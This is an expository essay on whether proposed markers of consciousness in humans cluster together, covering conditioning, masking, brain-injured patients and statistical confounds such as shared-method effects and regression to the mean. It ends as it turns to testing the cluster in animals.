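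Other evidence suggests that blinking can diverge from conscious expectation. In 1985 Pierre Perruchet made a puff follow a tone at random on half of the trials. After several puffs in a row, people expected the next one less, yet they blinked more. Weidemann and colleagues acknowledge this result, but researchers dispute whether the extra blinking reflects a learned association. In *Fast implicit and slow explicit learning of temporal context* (2025), volunteers learned to time a button press and also began to blink before an expected puff. For most of them, the timing of the blinks was not systematically related to the timing of the presses. This counts against treating every learned blink as a by-product of a deliberate response.

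#### Recent work on fear

Larger recent studies have mostly examined learned fear. Li, Menger and colleagues (2025), in *Contingency awareness and fear conditioning*, studied 895 people and varied features such as the instructions, the senses involved and whether participants had another task to do. The proportion who noticed the relationship between the cue and the unpleasant event ranged from 47% to 96%, and only those who noticed it showed conditioned responses. *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning* (2026) likewise reports no sign of conditioning in the behaviour or electrical brain activity of unaware people. Slower bodily responses, such as sweating, might show a different pattern, according to the paper. Rothermund, Kapinos and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term Contingency Learning Depends on Contingency Awareness*, similarly conclude that lasting learning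 depends on awareness of the relationship.

Findings conflict here too. *Rapid Unconscious Acquisition of Conditioned Fear with Low-Spatial-Frequency but Emotionally Neutral Stimuli* (2023) reports that people can unconsciously learn to fear blurred images within a few trials, and that the fear fades quickly once the unpleasant stimulus stops. An experiment that averaged over many trials might miss such a brief effect.

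Both sides in the eyeblink dispute find that human trace conditioning goes with awareness of the relationship between the stimuli, so that claim has held up well. The claim that delay conditioning does not need awareness is much less secure. Birch points out that trace conditioning could remain a marker even if delay conditioning also needed awareness, but trace conditioning would then be less distinctive. Its link with awareness might come from the way adults approach any task in which one event predicts another, whether or not there is a gap between the events.

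### Reversed rules, mixed senses and avoided words

For rapid reversal learning, Birch relies on an experiment by Travers, Frith and Shea (2018). Volunteers saw arrowheads pointing left or right, then indicated on which side of the screen a target had appeared. On some trials a mask kept them from consciously seeing the arrowheads. People responded faster in the direction the arrowheads pointed, even when the arrowheads were masked, so the brain had processed them.

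The experimenters also made the arrowheads predict the target's side, sometimes by pointing towards it and sometimes by pointing away. When they reversed the rule, volunteers who could see the arrowheads adapted within a block of 100 trials, but those who could not see them did not. The experimenters found no evidence that people learned to rely less on masked arrowheads when these became less accurate.

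This experiment is a closer test of the facilitation hypothesis than the work on conditioning, because it compares conscious with unconscious perception of the same kind of stimulus. Masking disrupted the learning but not the automatic push from the arrowheads, which shows that the push can occur without the learning. However, the result concerns the speed of learning, and people might learn a reversed rule unconsciously over thousands of trials. The mask may also have left the brain with less information about the arrowheads.

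The evidence on learning across the senses is more mixed. Palmer and Ramsey (2012) used the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips form one syllable changes which syllable a person hears. The effect vanished when they hid the lips by flash suppression, in which a changing pattern shown to one eye keeps a person from consciously seeing a picture shown to the other. They concluded that one sense can influence another without the person being conscious of the result, but only if the person consciously perceives the influencing stimulus.

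The McGurk effect is a momentary change in what someone hears, not learning, so its disappearance is only indirect evidence about whether people can learn a new connection between a sound and a picture. Scott, Samaha and colleagues tested such learning in 2018 and reported that people could associate sounds with pictures when they perceived both unconsciously. Birch objects that the sounds were spoken names, and that the experimenters excluded people who heard a name but perhaps not people who consciously heard an unrecognisable sound. He calls the evidence inconclusive. So far, cross-modal learning is a weaker candidate for the cluster than trace conditioning or rapid reversal.

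The word-completion task has an advantage over these three because conscious and unconscious perception of "frigid" have opposite effects on the answer, whereas in most tasks unconscious perception just has a smaller effect. But the answer may also depend on people's confidence and on whether they are paid, so a study using this task as a marker would need to record confidence and give everyone the same reward.

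Shea and Bayne mention another candidate sign. When people reach for an object, the size of a neighbouring object can affect how wide they open their hand, and this seems to happen only if they are conscious of the object they are reaching for. But the evidence that this effect and word avoidance depend on consciousness comes from separate experiments.

### Whether Owen's patient acted deliberately

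Research on brain injury is better for comparing markers, because hospitals often give the same patient several tests. Much of this work developed from scans of the woman Owen's group asked to imagine playing tennis. Her brain activity is a marker of deliberate action only if she meant to produce it, and Shea and Bayne consider two further reasons to doubt that she did.

Naccache asked why a patient who could decide to imagine tennis did not also decide to move, given that she had no known damage to the pathways that control movement. Shea and Bayne reply that people may form different sorts of intention separately. Patients with Parkinson's disease, for example, can form intentions in response to a stimulus but have trouble forming them spontaneously. Many vegetative patients also have nerve damage, wasted muscles or stiff joints that would keep them from moving, though nobody had checked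 whether she did.

The philosopher Neil Levy argued that people can act without consciousness. One study behind this argument reported that people walked more slowly after seeing words about old age. Other researchers later failed to reproduce that result, but people do perform many habitual actions without attending to them. Shea and Bayne answer that imagining a tennis match on command is not a habit. They add that even when an action is automatic, a person is usually conscious of whatever triggers it, just as a driver who steers without thinking still sees the road. So even if the woman's imagery was automatic, she may have consciously heard the instruction.

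Shea and Bayne suggest a more demanding test, in which the experimenter tells a patient to switch between imagining tennis and imagining her home whenever she hears a tone. The tone has no prior connection with either scene, so a patient who switched at the right times would have to remember and apply the instruction. They also point out that Owen's group had not analysed the later part of each 30-second period separately, or looked for the brief prefrontal activity that usually accompanies a voluntary choice.

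### How far tests agree in injured patients

Bodien and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, later compared hidden and visible obedience to commands in a much larger group of 353 patients. Patients counted as showing hidden obedience if a brain scan or an electrical recording showed that they were following an instruction.

| | Hidden response detected | No hidden response detected |
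|---|---|---|
| Visibly obeyed commands | 43 | 69 |
| Did not visibly obey commands | 60 | 181 |

The 60 patients in the lower left received the most attention, because a bedside examination would have missed their ability. The 69 in the upper right matter just as much for the question of clustering, because they could obey commands but the brain tests did not detect this ability. If the two results were unrelated, we would expect about 33 patients to pass both tests, and 43 did. The association is real but weak, with a correlation of about 0.14.

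Both tests are supposed to measure the same ability, so the correlation is probably weak because the brain tests are difficult. A patient has to imagine an action for many seconds, repeatedly, and may tire or lose track. Two markers could depend on the same underlying property and still correlate poorly if one often fails to detect it.

The perturbational complexity index agrees with bedside examination more closely. In *Stratification of Unresponsive Patients by an Independently Validated Index of Brain Complexity*, Casarotto and colleagues (2016) set a threshold using 150 healthy or injured people who could report on their experience, either at the time or after waking. They then tested patients who could not reliably communicate. The index was above the threshold in 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients, who show some signs of awareness, and in 9 of 43 vegetative patients. Because of the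 validation challenge, the comparison cannot show whether these nine were conscious or the index was wrong about them.

Bekinschtein and colleagues gave patients trace eyeblink training in *Classical Conditioning in the Vegetative and Minimally Conscious State* (2009). Some patients learned to tense the muscle around the eye before the air puff, and those who learned more tended to recover better. Healthy volunteers under general anaesthetic did not learn.

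#### Anticipating pain

In *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state*, Sangare, Munoz-Musat and colleagues (2024) devised a simpler test and compared it with other markers in 57 patients. An examiner touched the patient's middle finger for about two seconds, paused briefly, and then pressed hard on the fingernail. If the patient pulled her hand away at the gentle touch within three rounds, the examiner recorded that she had anticipated the pain across the pause. Patients who did not respond then had up to three rounds without the pause.

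| Diagnosis | Anticipated pain across a gap | Anticipated pain with or without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetative | 0 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Minimally conscious, no sign of language | 7 of 17 | 8 of 17 |
| Minimally conscious, with signs of language | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Doctors had made these diagnoses with a standard scale that scores responses such as following an object with the eyes. The scale does not include anticipating pain, so the agreement does not follow from how doctors define the diagnoses.

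Sangare and colleagues also note that no patient passed the version with a gap but failed the version without one, and they take this to support the test. They could not have found such a patient, because they gave the version without a gap only to people who had already failed the version with one. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether injured patients can show one of trace and delay learning without the other. The test also uses many fewer trials than ordinary conditioning usually takes.

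To test whether the same patients got used to a loud noise, an examiner clapped ten times above each patient's head, out of sight. A patient who blinked at every clap had not got used to the noise.

| | Anticipated pain | Did not anticipate pain |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped blinking at some claps | 22 | 14 |
| Blinked at every clap | 2 | 15 |
| Never blinked | 0 | 4 |

If the two signs were unrelated, about 15 patients would have shown both, but 22 did. The signs therefore meet the first condition for a nomological cluster, at least when chance is calculated without regard to the patients' diagnoses. In this sample, 92% of the patients who anticipated pain also got used to the clap.

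Diagnosis explains some of the association, since patients with better diagnoses did better on both tests, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. The published totals imply that among the 28 minimally conscious patients, at least 17 of the 18 who anticipated pain got used to the clap, compared with at most six of the ten who did not. But the minimally conscious patients differed greatly, and those with signs of language were much more likely to anticipate pain. The severity of their injuries could have affected both results.

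Patients who anticipated pain were also more likely to show a slow electrical brain wave that builds up before an expected sound, though the association was only borderline statistically significant. Unlike the conditioning that Bekinschtein's group had studied, anticipating pain did not predict who would recover consciousness within six months.

Sangare and colleagues measured several proposed markers in the same people and found that they tended to occur together. They suggest that anticipating pain shows that the cortex is contributing to behaviour, which need not involve conscious processing, and they do not conclude that the markers reveal consciousness. Widespread brain damage could also weaken many separate abilities at once, as the overlapping-parts model would predict. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the same patient repeatedly, because a patient's injury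 changes little from day to day while her responsiveness often changes a good deal. If her markers still appeared and disappeared together, the extent of the damage could not be the reason.

Shea and Bayne suggest using sleep in a similar way. Some vegetative patients show extra activity in language areas when they hear an ambiguous sentence, and moderate sedation removes this response in healthy people. Researchers could check whether the language response disappears during sleep along with the response to the tennis instruction.

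### Measuring the abilities together

None of the experiments on healthy people described above measured trace conditioning, reversal learning, cross-modal learning and word avoidance in the same volunteers. The experiments can suggest candidates for the cluster, but they can't show that someone who loses one of these abilities loses the others. In 2020 Birch was still calling for a systematic search for the abilities linked to consciousness and for the relationships between them.

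The 2013 eyeblink experiment by Lovibond and colleagues came closer than most studies to testing whether the proposed signs cluster in humans. Students pressed a button whenever they expected a puff of air, and for 79 of them the researchers could estimate when the presses began to follow the tone. Anticipatory blinks at the tone also increased after that point, so the two measures changed together within the same people. But both measured expectation of the same puff, and their agreement therefore adds little to the case for a cluster.

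Combining the existing experiments would not be straightforward, because "unaware" means something different in each.

| Ability | What the unaware volunteers lacked |
|---|---|
| Trace conditioning | Knowledge that the tone predicted the puff |
| Rapid reversal learning | Conscious sight of the arrowheads |
| McGurk effect | Conscious sight of the lips |
| Avoiding a word | Conscious sight of the word |

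A volunteer could see an arrowhead clearly without realising that it predicted anything, so she would count as aware by the second row's standard but not by the first's. If researchers pooled the results, the abilities might fail to correlate only because the experiments had varied different kinds of awareness.

A better design would use the same stimulus in every task. A faint shape could come before an air puff in one task, signal the side of a target in another under a rule that later reverses, and accompany a particular sound in a third. The experimenters would keep the shape equally faint in all of them and regularly ask volunteers whether they had seen it. They would have to compare blocks of trials, because a person can see the shape on one trial and miss it on the next, while learning builds up over many trials. Studying several kinds of learning in one group is feasible. Finke, Schippers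 and Klucken (2025), in *Intra-individual comparison of appetitive trace and delay conditioning in humans*, trained the same people in trace and delay versions of a task with rewards.

The facilitation hypothesis predicts that all three kinds of learning will be better in blocks where the volunteer usually sees the shape, even though the shape has not changed. Simple effects that do not depend on consciousness, such as an automatic push towards one response, should change much less. If everything improved equally, the volunteer might just have been more alert in those blocks. If seeing the shape helped with reversal learning but not the other two, there would be little reason to put the three in one cluster.

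## How shared methods can produce a cluster

Showing the same faint shape in every task would make the abilities easier to compare, but every score would then depend on one display and one way of asking volunteers what they saw. A flaw in either could make scores for unrelated abilities rise and fall together. This would be a shared-method effect, a correlation that comes from how researchers took their measurements rather than from what they measured.

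### Crossing traits with methods

Psychologists who study differences between people ran into this problem early. In 1920 E. L. Thorndike reported that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. He thought this was unreasonably high and blamed a "halo effect", in which a rater's general impression of someone affects every rating. But he was relying on common sense to rule out another explanation, because the same correlation could appear if intelligent teachers really did have better voices.

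Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe every test as a combination of a trait and a method, both of which affect the score. To separate the two influences, they recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations.

In an invented example, two traits are completely unrelated, and so are the two methods. In each score, 50% of the variation between people comes from the trait, 30% from the method and 20% from random error. If the method is a questionnaire, for instance, some people may tend to agree with whatever it asks. The correlation between two scores is the proportion of variation they share:

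| | Same method | Different methods |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Different traits | 0.3 | 0 |

A researcher who used only the questionnaire would find a correlation of 0.3 between the traits and might look for a common cause. She would discover her mistake only by adding the second method.

Data can satisfy Spearman's tetrad condition because of a shared method alone. Suppose a researcher measures four unrelated traits with the same questionnaire, and every pair correlates at 0.3 only because of how people answer questionnaires. The three products of correlations that the condition compares would all be 0.09, so a single factor would fit the data perfectly, but that factor would be people's answering style.

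Campbell and Fiske found that strong method effects were common. In a 1937 study of rats, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel. Repeated measurements of the same drive correlated about as highly, at 0.83 for hunger and 0.92 for thirst. But hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in a box where the rat had to get past an obstacle. The wheel scores seem to have reflected each rat's tendency to run more than its hunger or thirst.

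Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for a good set of measures:

1. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree substantially.
2. They should agree more than measures with neither trait nor method in common.
3. They should agree more than measures of different traits taken by the same method.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of relationships whichever methods the researcher uses.

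The invented example meets the first three criteria because 0.5 is higher than both 0 and 0.3. Campbell and Fiske thought most research on individual differences failed the third.

The design that personality researchers use needs a change before it can test a cluster of markers. They usually want measures of different traits to correlate weakly, whereas supporters of a cluster claim that different markers depend on one property. Either a common property or a shared method would make the markers correlate. When researchers measure each marker in a different way, some of the correlation should remain if one property produces the markers, but all of it should disappear if the shared method alone produces it.

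Tests that use different equipment can still require the same abilities. Shea and Bayne describe a test in which patients hear a series of names, including their own. In healthy people, one brain response to their own name is larger when they are counting how often it occurs than when they are just listening. Researchers found this difference in a group of 14 minimally conscious patients but not in a group of eight vegetative patients. This test uses electrodes and the tennis test used a scanner, but both require the patient to hear, understand and remember an instruction. A patient who could no longer understand speech would fail both, whether or not she was conscious.

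### The same reports behind every marker

Researchers usually accept a new marker because it agrees with what people say they saw. Those reports depend on each person's criterion, which is how sure they must be before saying they saw something. A cautious volunteer may deny seeing a shape that she saw only faintly.

Suppose a volunteer is conscious of a shape on 60 trials out of 100. Each of several abilities succeeds on 90% of the trials when she is conscious of the shape and on 10% of the others. If her reports are accurate, each ability succeeds 80 percentage points more often on the "seen" trials than on the "unseen" ones. If she is cautious and reports the shape on only 40 of the 60 trials when she is conscious of it, the other 20 are counted as "unseen". Each ability then succeeds on 22 of the 60 "unseen" trials, or 37%, and the difference shrinks to 53 points.

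In a group that includes both accurate and cautious volunteers, those who show a large benefit from consciousness in one task will tend to show one in the others. The volunteers differ only in how readily they say "yes", but a researcher could take this pattern as evidence that the benefits have a common source in the mind.

A cautious criterion also affects which new markers researchers accept. If volunteers report only what they are sure of, a brain response that matches their reports may be a marker of confidence. Other responses chosen the same way will share that bias, so they will agree with one another. Phillips's objection about starting points concerned the choice between subjective and objective measures, but a similar problem can arise among researchers who all rely on reports.

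The threshold for awareness also affects the results of conditioning experiments. In Clark and Squire's experiments, a volunteer could answer 12 of 17 questions about the sounds and air puffs correctly and still count as unaware. Taylor cites Lovibond and the psychologist David Shanks, who objected that this threshold was too high. With a lower threshold, more of the people who learned in the delay version would have counted as aware, and delay conditioning might have looked like another marker of consciousness.

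Researchers can reduce the effect of caution by changing the question. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* describes an experiment in which Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau showed volunteers a masked, tilted pattern in one of two intervals. Volunteers judged the tilt in both intervals, then chose which judgement to bet on. Even a cautious person who would deny seeing anything has to make that choice. Peters and Lau found similar thresholds for accurate judgement and for confidence, and no sign that healthy people could judge the pattern accurately without being aware of it. *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception* reports the same conclusion for faces. Some earlier evidence of unconscious perception may therefore have come from cautious reporting.

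Shea and Bayne think starting from reports is harmless if one natural property explains the whole cluster, because each marker is then direct evidence of that property. But before inferring the property from the cluster, researchers have to show that the markers do not agree merely because they were all calibrated against the same reports.

### When the mask weakens the signal

A mask can leave the brain with less information about a stimulus, so several abilities can fail together for a reason unrelated to awareness.

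Suppose that two abilities each succeed on 80% of unmasked trials and 20% of masked trials, with equal numbers of each, and that within each type of trial their successes are unrelated. Each ability succeeds on half of all trials, so if they were independent overall, both would succeed on 25% of trials. They actually succeed together on 34%. If reports of seeing the stimulus also fall from 80% to 20%, and are likewise unrelated to the abilities within each type of trial, report will appear to belong to the same cluster. These markers are correlated only because they all depend on the strength of the signal, and awareness plays no role in the example.

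The weakened-signal objection applies to most experiments that compare masked with unmasked stimuli, including the one in which volunteers failed to adapt when the meaning of masked arrowheads reversed. It would apply equally to such experiments on animals.

In 2006 Lau and Richard Passingham used a design that avoids much of this problem. Volunteers tried to identify a shape that appeared briefly before a second shape masked it. At two different delays between the shape and the mask, they were about equally accurate, but they said they had seen the shape more often at one delay than at the other. Because their accuracy was about equal, a large difference in how much information they had about the shape is unlikely to explain the difference in their reports.

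Researchers could use the same design to test a cluster. The weakened-signal objection would be much less convincing if trace conditioning, reversal learning and cross-modal learning all improved at the delay where people more often saw the shape, even though they identified it equally accurately at both delays. The objection would still have some force, because equal accuracy in one task does not guarantee equal information for the others. A volunteer might be able to tell a square from a diamond at both delays, but at one of them retain too little information to link the shape with a later event.

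A mask may also affect confidence directly. *Metacognitive evaluation of postdecisional perceptual representations* describes an experiment in which people judged the contrast of irises in pictures of eyes, which were sometimes followed by a mask of visual noise. The mask did not measurably change how well they could tell the contrasts apart, but it made their confidence judgements noisier. An experimenter who only matched accuracy across conditions would miss this effect. If confidence influenced several markers, such as report and avoiding a forbidden word, the mask could change them together while accuracy stayed the same.

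Another approach is to keep the mask almost constant and sort trials by what people report. In *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli*, volunteers saw faces and houses for about 17 milliseconds. The experimenters raised the mask's contrast by four percentage points after each "visible" response and lowered it by the same amount after each "invisible" one. This produced similar numbers of seen and unseen trials, but the mask's average contrast still differed between them, at 11.9% on unseen trials and 7.8% on seen ones. A careful analysis would have to compare trials with the same mask contrast.

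Using two very different ways to prevent awareness would help more. After people identify one target in a rapid series of images, they often miss a second target that appears 200 to 300 milliseconds later. Psychologists call this the attentional blink, and it occurs without a mask on the second target. *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms* reports an experiment in which 30 people looked for an illusory triangle, with the mask adjusted so that they were equally accurate under masking and during the attentional blink. The quality of their confidence judgements also matched, but their recorded brain activity differed.

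If the same markers disappeared under both procedures, a side effect peculiar to masks could not fully explain this. But both procedures make people less accurate than they are with an easily visible target. Even if accuracy is equal across the two procedures, it still differs between conscious and unconscious perception, so a full test would also need the kind of comparison Lau and Passingham made.

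### Choosing the unaware volunteers afterwards

Many experimenters test all their participants, measure how aware each one was, and then analyse only those who appear unaware. If these people still show some ability, the experimenters conclude that the ability does not require consciousness. Shanks (2016) argues in *Regressive research* that this procedure can produce the same result even when no unconscious process exists.

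Every awareness score contains some error. A person who was aware of a stimulus may score at chance because she lost concentration or guessed badly. When researchers select the lowest scorers, they tend to pick people whose errors lowered their scores, so the group's average score underestimates its awareness. On a separate test of ability, its members are no more likely than anyone else to be unlucky, so their average moves back towards the average for the whole sample, an effect called regression to the mean.

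Shanks simulated 200 people whose performance and awareness both depended on a single quantity, S:

performance = 100 × S + 30 × error

awareness = 0.3 × S + error

S varies from person to person around an average of 1, and each error varies randomly around 0. Performance might be the number of milliseconds by which a hidden word speeds up a response. Because error accounts for most of the variation in awareness scores, awareness and performance scores correlated at only 0.28. Performance averaged 101 overall and 64 among people whose awareness score was zero or less. An experimenter would normally report the second average as strong evidence of unconscious processing, but the simulation contains none, since anyone who truly lacked awareness would have an S of zero and an expected performance of zero.

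The size of the effect follows from a simple equation:

expected performance = correlation × awareness

With a correlation of 0.28, someone who scores 1.3 standard deviations below average on awareness should score only about 0.36 standard deviations below average on performance. If the awareness test were no better than tossing a coin, the correlation would be zero, and the "unaware" people would perform as well as everyone else.

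Shanks applies this to Clark and Squire's results. Awareness was almost uncorrelated with delay conditioning but correlated at about 0.7 with trace conditioning. The equation predicts that people selected as unaware will perform about average in the delay version and well below average in the trace version, which is what Clark and Squire found. Shanks concedes that regression does not explain why the two correlations were so different. That difference may still be evidence about consciousness, but the "unaware" group's success in the delay version is not additional evidence.

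Selection after the fact can also create a false cluster. Suppose researchers classify 100 people as unaware, but 20 of them were aware. Two abilities each appear in 90% of the aware people and 10% of the others, and are otherwise unrelated. Each ability will appear in 26 people (18 who were aware and 8 who were not), so about 7 people would show both by chance, but about 17 will. The researchers might conclude that an unconscious mechanism links the two abilities, when the link comes entirely from the people they misclassified. The same can happen when they select trials on which a volunteer reported seeing nothing.

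A group's scoring at chance on an awareness test is not enough to show that the group was unaware. Shanks describes an analysis of 67 experiments on how people learn the layout of a display. None had found significant awareness of the layouts, but when he and his colleagues pooled the results, they found a small, reliable amount. The individual tests had only about a 20% chance of detecting it.

Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023), in *Progressing, not regressing*, accept Shanks's criticism but try to save the practice of excluding aware volunteers. Their method estimates how large an effect misclassification alone could produce. They first set a stricter cutoff, below which almost everyone should be truly unaware, and shuffle the labels on these people's trials to remove any effect. They then repeatedly simulate new awareness scores for everyone, so that some aware people fall below the original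 cutoff by chance. They count the observed effect as genuine if it is larger than 95% of the simulated effects.

The method confirmed two of five reported unconscious effects in published data. Other corrections confirmed one or none, partly because some left too few people to analyse. A result can therefore depend on how researchers handle the people they exclude. The comparison doesn't show which correction is best, because nobody knows the right answer for these data.

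Better measurement would also reduce the problem, but it takes many trials. Yaron and colleagues calculate that when guessing gives 50% accuracy, a researcher needs 23 trials for a 90% chance of detecting awareness in someone aware enough to answer correctly 80% of the time. The researcher needs 213 trials if awareness raises accuracy to only 60%, and 866 if it raises it to 55%. Experimenters are most likely to misclassify people with such faint awareness.

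### Keeping the markers that fit a theory

Researchers can also create a cluster through their choice of what to measure and publish. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 brain responses that have nothing to do with report and keeps those that correlate positively with it at the 5% significance threshold. About five will pass by luck, and report will appear to belong to a cluster of six markers. Testing the five responses on new volunteers would expose the mistake, but a laboratory whose theory predicted those responses may see little reason to.

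The ConTraSt database, which Itay Yaron, Lucia Melloni, Michael Pitts and Liad Mudrik published in 2022, indicates how closely methods and conclusions are linked. It covers 412 experiments from 365 papers, published between 2001 and 2019, that interpreted findings about the brain in terms of at least one of four theories: global workspace theory, recurrent processing theory, integrated information theory and higher-order theory, which holds that a state is conscious when the brain also represents itself as being in that state.

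The database's creators trained a computer program to predict which theories an experiment supported from its methods alone. They left out higher-order theory, for which they had only 12 experiments. The program was right about 80% of the time, compared with 68% for predictions based only on how often experiments supported each theory.

The best predictor was whether an experiment compared whole states, such as sleep and wakefulness, or particular contents, such as seeing and not seeing a face. Of the experiments that supported integrated information theory, 79% studied states, while 97% of those that supported recurrent processing theory studied contents. When the creators analysed the two kinds of experiment separately, methods did not reliably predict which theory a state experiment supported. For content experiments, the technique of recording brain activity raised accuracy only from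 57% to 63%. Much of the original 80% accuracy therefore came from the theories' different subject matter, which need not involve any bias.

Other findings are harder to explain that way. Only 15% of the experiments challenged a theory. Taken together, the results suggested that almost the entire brain is involved in consciousness, but the experiments that supported each theory pointed largely to the areas that theory predicted. Timing followed the same pattern. Among experiments designed to test a theory, those that supported global workspace theory linked consciousness to brain activity that began or peaked at about 340 milliseconds on average, compared with about 228 milliseconds for those that supported recurrent processing theory.

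Anyone who assembled a list of markers from the research on one theory would therefore find that they fitted together well, partly because researchers with similar expectations had chosen them. The disagreements that Irvine emphasises would appear only when lists from different theories were compared. Only 7% of the experiments in the database tested the predictions of more than one theory. Del Pin, Skóra and colleagues (2021) likewise found in *Comparing theories of consciousness* that most papers concentrate on a single theory, and in *Theory as adversarial collaboration* Cleeremans sees "almost no dialogue" between the four theories.

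A newer database, described in *The UnconTrust Database for Studies of Unconscious Processing*, draws on 793 papers about whether people can process meaning or direct their attention without awareness. It records how each experiment prevented and measured awareness, and whether the researchers selected people or trials afterwards. A reader could use it to check whether an ability seems to need consciousness only in experiments that use one kind of mask.

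### Measures without report

If reports introduce a shared bias, researchers can stop asking for them. When each eye is shown stripes that drift in a different direction from the other eye's, people see one set at a time, and small movements of their eyes tend to follow the set they currently see. Researchers can therefore track what a volunteer sees without asking her to press a button. This removes the brain activity involved in deciding, remembering the instructions and moving a finger.

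Using eye movements in place of reports does not completely remove the dependence on reports. Researchers know that these eye movements follow what people see because they first compared the movements with reports. If people had reported only what they saw clearly, the eye-movement measure would have the same limitation. And as Taylor's discussion of Block's puzzle made clear, a volunteer who is not reporting what she sees presumably still has access to it.

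Experiments without report can also share methods. In the ConTraSt database, 85% of the experiments that supported integrated information theory did not use reports, largely because they studied people who were asleep, anaesthetised or severely injured. Markers may agree across those experiments because the conditions changed so much of the brain at once. It would be better to test the same volunteers with and without report and check whether the markers still agree.

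### Agreeing on the test with a rival

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories design an experiment together and agree beforehand on which results would count against each theory. This makes it harder for either side to keep only the measures that suit it. The largest example in consciousness research is the Cogitate Consortium, which published its methods and predictions before testing global workspace theory against integrated information theory. According to ARC-COGITATE, the project's website, the researchers amended the plan after developing their analyses on the first third of the data from one experiment. They could then test those analyses on the remaining data.

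The consortium published its results in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Some predictions of both theories failed. The workspace theory's prediction about the prefrontal cortex did poorly, which also counts against versions of higher-order theory that share it. Integrated information theory's most distinctive failed prediction was about connections between brain areas. Research designed by one side alone had rarely produced results like these.

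The consortium looked for brain activity that matched features of what people were seeing, such as category, orientation and duration, instead of comparing seen with unseen stimuli. This avoids the problems of that comparison, including the weakened-signal objection, but the results cannot show whether several markers disappear together when a person loses consciousness of a stimulus. Testing for a cluster would need its own adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of different theories choose the markers and methods together.

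Collaboration cannot remove a flaw that both sides share. If both trust the same kind of report, they may agree in advance to a test that cannot detect an overly cautious criterion. Publishing the data helps, because outsiders can try other analyses. Khalaf, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception*, have published the functional MRI scans of 118 of the project's participants. Still, Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, find that even the most widely debated evidence has done little to move disputes between theories forward, so a failed prediction may persuade fewer people than the test's designers hoped.

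### Wakefulness and other confounds

Shea and Bayne address a similar problem when they demand that researchers separate consciousness from wakefulness. In a sample that mixes sleeping and waking people, sleep adds variation to every score, as the questionnaire does in the invented example.

To separate the effects of wakefulness and consciousness, researchers need cases where one may be present without the other, such as a sleeper having a vivid dream, who is conscious, or a vegetative patient with her eyes open, who is awake but may not be conscious. If a group of brain responses appeared in dreamers and disappeared in dreamless sleepers, wakefulness could not explain the difference, since both are asleep. Shea and Bayne also propose checking which markers stay together in people with Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease or epilepsy, who are presumably still conscious. A marker that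 disappears in such people while they are conscious may depend on an ability that the disease has damaged.

The same reasoning applies to attention, the strength of the signal and the readiness to say "yes". But researchers can control for too much. If consciousness itself makes people more accurate, as the facilitation hypothesis suggests, a design that holds accuracy constant in every task will remove the effect being studied. Researchers should match accuracy on one simple task, such as naming the shape, and leave the abilities in the proposed cluster free to vary. Attention is harder to control for because, if workspace theorists are right, holding it constant may also hold consciousness constant.

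### A test for a claimed cluster

If a cluster of markers indicates a common property, the markers should still cluster when researchers change the other things they share. Researchers could start with the three kinds of learning in the facilitation hypothesis. In each block of trials, they would measure each kind of learning in two ways, such as with button presses and with a brain response. They would use the same two measures for a control task that seems not to need consciousness, such as one in which arrowheads automatically bias a response.

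Some blocks would use masking and others the attentional blink. Within each procedure, the experimenters would look for settings at which volunteers named the shape equally well but differed in how often they saw it. Supporters of rival theories would agree on the measures and cutoffs beforehand. The analysis would include every volunteer, regardless of how aware they were of the shape.

If each score again consists of 50% ability, 30% method and 20% error, and one property accounts for all the variation in the three abilities, the two explanations predict these correlations:

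| Measures compared | One property behind the abilities | Unrelated abilities with a shared method |
|---|---|---|
| Two abilities, same method | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Two abilities, different methods | 0.5 | 0 |
| An ability and the control task, same method | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| An ability and the control task, different methods | 0 | 0 |

Real figures would be less tidy, because no two methods are completely independent and a common property would probably account for only part of each ability. Overlap between the methods would raise both the zeros and the 0.5. The cluster passes this part of the test if, across different methods, the abilities correlate clearly more with one another than with the control task. Abilities that strengthen one another or share parts could also pass, so researchers would still need interventions to identify the cause.

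The correlations should also appear in both the masking blocks and the attentional blink blocks. If they appeared only with masking, the most likely explanation would be a side effect of the mask. The abilities might stop improving together once volunteers could name the shape equally well whether or not they usually saw it. In that case, the original cluster probably came from differences in how much information reached the brain.

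## Testing for the cluster in animals, infants and machines

Human volunteers can say whether they saw a masked shape, and researchers can compare their answers with every other marker. Birch designed his programme for subjects that can't report what they saw, such as bees. Researchers would establish which abilities consciousness helps with in humans, look for the same abilities in another species, and then test whether a single procedure switches them all off together.

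### Why the programme does not start from a theory

Birch uses the term "theory-heavy" for approaches that apply a complete theory of human consciousness to animals. His main example is global workspace theory. The human workspace broadcasts information to systems for speech, planning, reasoning and much else, and the evidence for the theory comes from adults who have all of these systems. Other animals have only some of them, and the theory does not specify how many an animal can lack and still be conscious. Very simple robots would be conscious if any kind of broadcast were enough, whereas no other animal would be if the full human set were necessary. To choose a point in between, researchers would already have to know which animals are conscious.

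Merker's midbrain theory requires much less. It holds that experience doesn't need a cortex, and that the midbrain structures that combine information from the senses and guide the body towards objects are enough. In 2016 the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued that a region of the insect brain called the central complex does the same job, so insects probably have experiences too.

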